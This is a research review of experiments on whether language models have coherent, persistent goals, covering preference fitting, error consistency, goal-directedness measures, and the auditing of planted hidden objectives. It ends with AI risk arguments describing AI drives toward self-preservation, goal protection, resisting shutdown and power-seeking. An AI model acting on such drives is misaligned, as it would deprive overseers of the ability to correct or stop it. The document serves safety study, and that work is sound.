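### Preferences in language models

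Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of language models were coherent. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the two outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent.

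They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for x is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84 per cent of the time. When the fit is good, a single noisy ranking explains the choices.

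The fit improved as the language models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin-tossing would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

Two further tests come closer to measuring goals. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 two-step scenarios in which an early state makes a good or bad ending more likely. Larger models rated the early states more consistently with the endings those states tended to lead to. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion, so the models seem to have valued some states as means. In the second, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would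 save from a fire, and the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The results are good evidence that the answers have a stable structure, but weaker evidence of goals, because no answer brought about an outcome. In the standard question, the model reads two observations about the world and is asked which implied state it prefers. It isn't told that choosing one prevents the other, so it may be judging which would be better news.

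The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this from the model's choices between saving different numbers of people, using a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number saved. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. Forcing a choice doesn't by itself create a preference, since an even split counts as indifference. But a model that slightly and consistently favors one option when forced to choose might never act on that preference if it could decline to choose.

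Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order of the answers, often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several wordings and different option labels. Both findings can be true, because averaging over both orders of the options can produce a stable ranking even when a single answer depends on which option came first.

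### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the preference questions about religions, animal species, countries and policies with seven models. The fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices.

Next they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt, and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without being told which version of the prompt each came from.

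| What the researchers compared | Share of judgements won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models did better work when urged on, so they had room to improve. Their work got worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, so they didn't simply ignore what it would fund. They may still have doubted that the sponsor existed, or their training may have made them respond to the harmful wording rather than the consequence. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a model can rank outcomes coherently without pursuing the ones it ranks highest.

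In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices less hypothetical by having 20 models perform the tasks they picked. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and their training objectives don't explain some of these, such as a preference for leisure. Wang and colleagues measured which task a model takes on, whereas Zhou and Ackerman measured how well it does a task it has been given. The two results are compatible because a preference may determine what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works afterwards.

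### Consistency between repeated runs

When a model fails at a task, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, take consistent mistakes as a sign that a model is pursuing the wrong objective, and erratic ones as a sign that it is pursuing none. They give a model the same task many times and split its error:

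error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of the answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, both summed over all the questions in a set. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The split is easiest to work out by hand with the Brier score, one of three versions the paper uses. For a multiple-choice question, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0, and the error is the squared distance from the correct answer. A wrong answer therefore scores 2. These are the results for a question with four options:

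| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four options equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Right 99 times in 100, otherwise one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets and sampling three answers with each. For the software problems, they recorded which unit tests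 each program passed and compared the results with a perfect score.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

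Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with model size at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard ones.

The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function, in this case one with four variables. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. Error-incoherence rose along the path for every size, though it levelled off in smaller networks once they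 lost the correct route. The networks always chose their most probable next output, so the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem.

Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that is right half the time, averaging four answers cuts variance from 0.5 to 0.125 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, but bias stays at 0.5. Agents can rarely use this method on actions, because they can't undo the first attempt and try again.

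### The survey behind the idea

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some drew up a list of 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

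The raters disagreed widely about coherence, probably because the question combined several ideas. The question covered how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how well it avoids undermining itself. A person who raises children, runs a business and plays the cello would score low on having one fixed goal but may rarely work against themselves. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may see clever plans as incoherent because they don't understand them.

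Hägele and colleagues present the survey alongside their experiments, but the survey measured a different property from the one the experiments did. Someone with many goals may do exactly the same thing each time they face the same task, while a thermostat, which has only one goal, may act inconsistently if its sensor is faulty.

### Objections and a reply

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a nearly perfect model can have very high error-incoherence, such as one with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. The last row of the table above shows the same effect. The model that is right 99 times in 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99, while one that guesses at random has 0.50. The post adds that a rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, counts as perfectly coherent.

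Both examples are correct. Hägele and colleagues say in their blog post that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. That is reasonable to measure, but a reader also needs the total error, and can't tell from either number whether the system has a goal.

Bias doesn't have to come from a wrong goal either. The post argues that the smallest networks in the optimiser experiment missed the minimum because they lacked the ability to reach it. A model that misunderstands a point of chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time while trying to give the right one. Variation isn't always a failure. A commenter notes that randomising is the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

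Another commenter argues that the result for reasoning length is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes. This objection is weaker, because mistakes can become more frequent without becoming more erratic. If a model makes the same mistake on every hard question, its error rises while its error-incoherence falls.

The comparison of longer and shorter answers to the same question has a better alternative explanation. A short argument may support only one plausible answer, whereas longer arguments can make several defensible. Answers with long reasoning would then vary more because of the question, regardless of who answered it. Similar accuracy in the longer and shorter halves doesn't rule this out.

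One of the paper's authors replied to the post that "coherence" was a confusing name and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author distinguished this from consistency among the errors within a single transcript, which the paper didn't study. The revised versions use the term "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the result for long tasks as the most robust finding and the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

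### Change along a run

Three mice that each take ten steps in a corridor illustrate the difference between samples and transcripts. As with the unit tests, a step towards the cheese scores 1, a step away scores 0, and the target is ten 1s.

| Mouse | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin once, then keeps to that direction | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
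| Tosses a coin at every step | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always takes five steps towards the cheese, then five away | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first mouse is steady within each run and the second is aimless, but their scores are identical. The third turns round halfway and scores as perfectly consistent, because it turns round at the same point every time. Error-incoherence measured over whole runs therefore can't show whether a system keeps to a goal within a run.

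A rise in error-incoherence during an episode also doesn't show that pursuit of the goal is weakening. Suppose a mouse walks down a wide corridor along a line 5 centimetres to the left of the correct one. At each step it veers 1 centimetre left or right at random and never corrects itself. Bias² stays at 25, while variance grows by 1 with every step. Error-incoherence is 0.5 after 25 steps and 0.8 after 100, although the mouse behaves the same way throughout. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it. The lack of correction does suggest that the mouse's guidance is weak, but the guidance was no stronger at the start.

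Restarting from the middle of a run would be more informative. Restarted after five steps, copies of the mouse that tossed one coin would all continue in the same direction, while copies of the mouse that tosses a coin at every step would scatter. Copies of the mouse that turns round would agree with one another before and after the turn, so the researcher would also need to record which way they went.

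Researchers can also repeat preference questions during a run. Mazeika and colleagues inserted them at ten points in long records of software work. They report that the utilities of seven sampled outcomes hardly moved, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07 for GPT-4o mini. If those slopes are per checkpoint, the largest implies a change of about 0.6 over the whole record, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

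This is direct evidence about change over time, but only in what the model says it prefers. The same model, GPT-4o mini, also drifted substantially from its assigned goal in the investment experiments. The software records, unlike the investment task, gave it no reason to change its preferences. Preferences may also depend on the role a model is playing, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) argues, so a change of role partway through a task could change them without making the preferences before or after it incoherent.

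An experimenter could combine the two approaches by asking the investment model each quarter whether it prefers higher profits or lower emissions, and comparing the answers with its purchases. If both shifted together, that would suggest a change of goal. If the answers stayed the same while the purchases drifted, the preference questions would have missed the change that mattered. The questions might remind the model of its goal, so the experimenter should ask separate copies and leave the original undisturbed.

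## How a measure could be validated

Goal-directedness can't be measured directly, so nobody can check a score against the true value the way a doctor can check a blood-pressure cuff against a sensor inside an artery. Xu and Rivera had no agreed answers to test their classifiers against, because definitions of goal-directedness differ so much. They couldn't use good performance as a substitute either, because one thing they wanted to find out was whether training for performance makes a system goal-directed.

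Researchers can still collect indirect evidence. A good measure of goal-directedness should pass five tests:

- When an experimenter gives a system a goal, the measure finds it.
- The score doesn't fall just because the system lacks an ability.
- The score agrees with measures that work in a different way.
- The score helps to predict what the system will do in new conditions.
- The score matches what researchers find inside the system.

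No published measure has faced all five in full:

| Measure | Planted goals | Ability | Other measures | New conditions | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agent or device description | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Capability-conditioned goal-directedness | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Xu and Rivera's classifiers | Yes | No | Yes, and failed | Partly | Partly |
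| Arghal and colleagues' grid tests | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

### Planted goals

Known goals are easiest to build into small programs. In CliffWorld, the experimenters knew each policy's reward function and its share of random moves, so they could check that MEG fell as that share increased. This kind of test can be too easy, because if the agent makes exactly the kind of mistakes the measure assumes, the measure will recover the goal almost by definition. The agent should therefore be built by a method that doesn't rely on the measure's assumptions about mistakes.

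Researchers can also plant objectives in language models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three, each added to a Mistral model and a Qwen model with a small set of extra weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each model showed its objective on prompts meant to elicit it but not on harmless control prompts. *AuditBench* (2026) also tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

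In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a language model's objective from its behaviour. Their method gives a probability distribution over objectives, which narrows with more evidence, and flags prompts for which the inferred objective shouldn't be trusted. Training a model on the inferred reward reduced its toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward.

No published study appears to have tried MEG or a step-by-step measure on models like these. Anyone who does should check whether the experimenter planted a goal or only a rule that links one kind of question to one kind of answer. A model that praises Lunaria Mousse whenever someone mentions pudding may have learned only such a rule. In that case it is a device, and a high goal-directedness score would be a mistake. An obstacle would help to tell the two apart. If the user bans the brand name, a model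 with the goal of promoting the dessert should look for another way to promote it, perhaps by describing it or steering the conversation to shopping.

A planted goal also shows only that a goal is present, not how strong it is. An experimenter could vary the amount of training and check whether the measure ranks the resulting models correctly.

### Separating pursuit from ability

Everitt and colleagues designed their measure for this test. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is:

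GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, 0 means it performed at chance level, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, two of them 9 cm high and two 5 cm high. Picking two at random gives 14 cm on average. The model can measure well enough to always tell the tall blocks from the short ones, so it would build an 18 cm tower every time if it fully used its ability. It builds the 18 cm tower three times in four and a 14 cm tower otherwise, for an average of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75. A model with poorer measuring skills, which could average only 17 cm at its best, would score 1 for the same results.

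Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible, and state the answer | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
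| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. One reading of an 8 cm block is off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of four readings is off by about 0.4 cm. The models were told that there was no limit on the number of measurements. In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

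To work out how well each model would perform if it fully used its abilities, the researchers first had it estimate the heights of individual blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation took real block heights, added errors drawn from the model's record, and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used a similar method for the other tasks.

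The eight models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was within the margin of error. Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort.

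Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, but built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

The goal-directedness scores differed from task success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers about as well within the task as they did in isolation. The GPT-4 models built towers almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so their scores were lower.

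Longer conversations could have caused the shortfall, since models often do worse when they have more text to process. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause.

However, the method can miss slack that is also present when the model does a subtask on its own. Suppose a model could reach 18 cm with careful measuring but takes one reading per block even when measuring is its only job. The simulation then predicts 17 cm, and the model scores 1 for reaching 17 cm. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume a small subtask needs less goal-directedness than a large task. A score below 1 is therefore more reliable evidence of slack than a score of 1 is of full effort. They also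 left out runs in which a model failed to finish, usually within about 100 steps. Such runs were rare for the better models, but in some of the excluded runs the model may have lost track of its goal.

The score is also unstable when ability makes little difference. If random choice gives 14 cm and full ability gives 14.4 cm, a model that averages 14.3 cm again scores 0.75. An error of 1 mm in its average would move the score to 0.5 or 1.

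One result bears on whether goal-directedness changes during a task. The best models made less effort when measuring, which comes early, but not when building, which comes at the end. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether the models become less impatient as they near the end. But measuring and building are different jobs, so comparing them can't show whether timing matters. A task that required measuring at both the start and the end would be a fairer test.

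### Newer models

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024. They also tried reasoning models but left them out because these models kept inventing the environment's replies. No published study appears to have repeated the block tasks with reasoning models or with any model from 2026.

The closest recent evidence comes from studies that compare a model's knowledge with its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference a "knowing-doing gap". For example, a model may correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game but fail to act on the prediction.

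*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used problems about false beliefs to measure the gap between answering and acting. In one version of each problem the model answered a question, and in the other it had to plan and act. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing were about an eighth as high in the action version. At that ratio, a model that answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly would pass about 54 per cent of the action tasks. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between the two versions.

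The gap could mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fully use what it knows, or that it plans poorly, since acting on a belief takes planning and the questions don't test that. Everitt and colleagues would measure planning separately and count it among the model's abilities before attributing the rest of the gap to weak pursuit of the goal.

### Agreement with other measures

Everitt and colleagues compared their goal-directedness scores with two simpler signs of persistence. In the first, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Among five of the models, those that rebuilt more tended to have higher scores, but the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

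The second sign was how many times a model measured a block when its only task was to estimate the block's height. Each extra reading helps less than the one before, so a model that keeps measuring is putting in effort for a small return. The median number of readings matched the ranking for every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched it much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. More readings in the subtask make a model look more able, which raises the standard for the main task and tends to lower the model's score, so the agreement isn't built into the formula.

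Another check is to vary a model's motivation and see whether its results change. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash either a prompt to "really go for it" or one saying that its answer didn't matter and there was no point in trying. On the Information Gathering task, the first prompt improved the towers it built and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

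Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, compared self-reports, choices and performance in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model how motivated it was to do a task, on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the question was repeated. When a model later had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, it tended to pick the one it had rated higher. Its ratings also correlated with the quality of its work, as judged by a language model (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41).

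Ability could produce much of this apparent agreement between independent measures. Models gave high ratings to coding tasks and low ratings to tasks no model could finish, such as counting to a billion. Ratings of mastery and lack of fear correlated with overall motivation at 0.80. A model that prefers tasks it is good at will show the same pattern even if it tries equally hard at everything.

The study's prompts avoid this problem because the task stays the same. Telling models that a task was meaningless or futile reduced the quality and length of their work. Prompts meant to motivate them, such as a promised reward of $1,000, raised their reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work. A measure based on self-report would therefore have recorded an increase that often didn't appear in the work.

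### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

If a mouse wants cheese, an observer should be able to predict what it will do when the cheese moves. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out the limits of such predictions in a favourable case. They assume the observer knows the agent's goal, and the agent always picks the action it expects to serve that goal best. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the conditions where the observer watched it.

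Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for all of them and B for half. Among the other 60 per cent, each treatment works for a third. A therefore works for 60 per cent of all patients and B for 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes A.

Now every patient starts taking a second drug that brings their blood pressure to the level the 40 per cent already had. It seems obvious that the AI will stay with A. But the other patients may differ in hidden ways, and no data show how they would respond at the new level. The AI might believe that A would fail for all of them and that B would work for all of them:

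| What the AI believes about the other 60 per cent | A works for | B works for | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would fail and B would work | 40% | 80% | B |
| A would work and B would fail | 100% | 20% | A |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen. On that evidence, A's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer could rule one out if more patients had already been at the new level. With the same success rates at that level, A would be the certain choice if more than two-thirds of patients had already been there.

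Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one remains. Watching the agent in several sets of conditions narrows the range of actions it might take. If the observer knows that something about the environment has changed but not how, past behaviour cannot rule out any action.

These assumptions are generous, and relaxing them widens the range. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar conditions may be slightly wrong, the lower limit for A's advantage falls from −40 to about −55 points. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which is satisfied at least 90 per cent of the time when the official indicator is good, the limit is −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the official one, the limit is −100, and the past provides no guidance.

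Uncertainty about the goal matters most for AI systems with unfamiliar training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. If an engineer's labels are always right during training, the model may learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only on code that the engineer misjudges.

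A prediction can fail even when the measure is correct about the agent's goal and the degree to which the agent pursues it, because the agent may have believed something unexpected about the new conditions. A fair test uses changes whose effects the agent has had a chance to learn, or checks the agent's beliefs separately.

A measure is easier to validate when the experimenter can set the agent's goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers composite goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or reaching either of two. Levine explains that an agent that copes with a large enough family of such goals must have an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an algorithm can extract this model from the agent's policy, even if the agent usually fails. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain n steps together, so chains of 100 steps give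 estimates about five times as accurate as chains of 4.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that an observer can't identify an agent's model of the world just by watching its policy. Without specific probes, the observer may construct a world model that makes the behaviour look sensible but is inaccurate.

Researchers have applied only mild versions of this test to published goal-directedness scores. Everitt and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed roughly the same across their four tasks, which suggests that a model's score on one task helps predict its score on another. But all four tasks used blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

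### Looking inside

Xu and Rivera score a policy by how it probably came about. In one version, they compared policies trained on dense rewards, where nearly every state has some value, with policies trained on sparse rewards, where only a few states do. The agent should need more foresight when rewards are sparse. If a classifier gives a policy probability p of having come from sparse rewards, the policy's goal-directedness score is p / (1 − p), so a p of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

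They tried this in Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies on random sparse rewards, which were nonzero in only 1 per cent of states, and 50 on random dense ones. The classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups, but rated policies trained on the game's own reward as strongly dense, although that reward is somewhat sparse.

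The classifiers did worse on a further check, in which Xu and Rivera took policies that played the game and changed 70 to 80 of their actions at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scrambled policies should have scored lower, but they scored about the same. Swapping every action for another one also made no difference, as long as a taxi that had been staying put still did so. The classifiers seem to have learned how often a policy stays where it is. Xu and Rivera report this as negative evidence and suggest that the definition of coherence behind the check may also be at fault.

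The classifiers that used LLaMA-2-7B's internal activity did better. One classifier, given only examples from versions trained on one random token or on all tokens, placed a version trained on ten tokens between the two. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, gives one signal per text, and a classifier labelled a model trained this way as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

The main objection is that learning from sparse rewards is not the same as having a goal. An experimenter can train a mouse by rewarding every step towards the cheese or only the last one, and the mouse may turn out the same either way. The link is even weaker for the language model. The error on a randomly chosen token equals, on average, the mean error over all tokens, so both kinds of training push the model towards the same predictions. Training on one token is noisier, and the classifier may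 have detected that noise rather than goal-directedness.

Intervening on a model's internals gives better evidence than reading them, because it can show what causes the behaviour. In the study with Lunaria Mousse, the researchers found internal features linked to each planted objective. When they turned these features down, expression of the objectives fell from 100 per cent to zero. Turning them down only while the model read the prompt had no effect, so the intervention had to continue while the model wrote its answer.

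Arghal and colleagues come closest to comparing a model's behaviour with a goal inside the model. Their grid-world probes decode where the model places the goal, but not how strongly the model pursues it. So far, there is no internal measurement to compare with a score for strength of pursuit.

### An experiment for step-by-step measures

A step-by-step measure has to detect changes in pursuit at the right time, so a good test lets the experimenter control when those changes happen. The simplest version uses a programmed mouse in a corridor. The mouse steps towards the cheese with probability 0.9 while a hidden switch is on, and with probability 0.5 while it is off. After every step, the experimenter puts the cheese ten squares away again, on the left or the right at random. This makes every decision equally hard and ensures that a habit of turning right takes the mouse towards the cheese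 no more often than chance.

The switch flips at random times, and the people computing the scores don't know when. They also don't know which of these episodes they are looking at:

| Episode | Score for cheese | Highest score for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal on throughout | Steady | Steady |
| Steps to the cheese 70 per cent of the time throughout | Steady but lower | Steady but lower |
| Goal on for half the episode, then off | Falls | Falls |
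| Changes from cheese to water halfway | Falls | Steady |
| Loses its sense of smell halfway but still wants cheese | Steady, if the measure allows for what the mouse knows | Steady, on the same condition |

The second and third mice have the same average success rate. The water is placed independently of the cheese.

The experimenter then counts how many real changes the measure detects, how many steps it takes to detect them, and how often it reports a change that didn't happen. Some delay is unavoidable if the measure uses only the recorded moves. Even someone who knew both probabilities and exactly when to start looking would need about seven steps, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the switch was off, so a measure that takes eight or nine steps performs well.

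The researcher can remove the delay by restarting the mouse ten times from the same step. If the researcher judges the goal to be on when at least eight of the ten first moves go towards the cheese, that judgement is correct for 93 per cent of steps with the goal on and 95 per cent of steps with it off.

For a language model, the experimenter could train in a goal, then turn down the internal feature that represents it during randomly chosen turns. The task could be a series of tower problems of equal difficulty in random order, so that late turns are no harder than early ones. Turning down the feature might also damage the model's abilities, so the experimenter would turn it down in the same way in a fresh copy and test that copy on the subtasks alone, such as measuring blocks. If the copy measures blocks as well as it does with the feature left unchanged, lost ability doesn't explain the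 change.

A step-by-step measure would fail if it showed changes about as often in episodes where the agent pursued its goal steadily as in episodes where it didn't. It would also fail if its score dropped whenever the problems got harder, even though the agent was still pursuing the goal, or if it did no better than a rule that ignores the agent and assumes that pursuit fades with time.

The researcher could test for a subtler failure by fitting both a step-by-step measure and a single whole-episode number to the first part of each run, then using them to predict the next few actions. If the step-by-step measure predicted no better, even in episodes where the experimenter had turned the goal off, its ups and downs would be noise, and the single number would be the better description.

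## What arguments about AI risk need from coherent goals

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be dangerous begins with a system that has the wrong goal and ends with that system taking power from people. The argument may be weaker than it looks if a system's goal-directedness can fade or change direction within an hour. How much weaker depends on which steps of the argument require a lasting goal.

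### From a wrong goal to power

Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being harmed and acquire resources, even if their goals look harmless. He calls these tendencies drives and expects them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) uses a chess robot to make the case for self-protection. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

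In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not share any human goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things, such as survival and resources, help an agent achieve nearly any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

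The most careful statement comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
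3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

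Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

Carlsmith stresses that the step from a wrong goal to power-seeking is an empirical claim. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goal, sends power to only one of two towns during storms. That is harmful, but the system isn't seeking power unless it also does something like hacking into other computers to plan its deliveries or resisting removal. Training might produce systems that never consider such plans. Carlsmith hopes it will but thinks this would be delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is able to notice. There is some evidence that systems do notice. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, the agents learned to seize and lock up blocks and ramps, although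 their rewards depended only on who saw whom and their goal had to last for only one game.

The three writers assume different things about how long goals last. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to turn their goals into explicit utility functions and defend them. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system maximises expected utility, plans in all circumstances, or has objectives that are long-term or constant.

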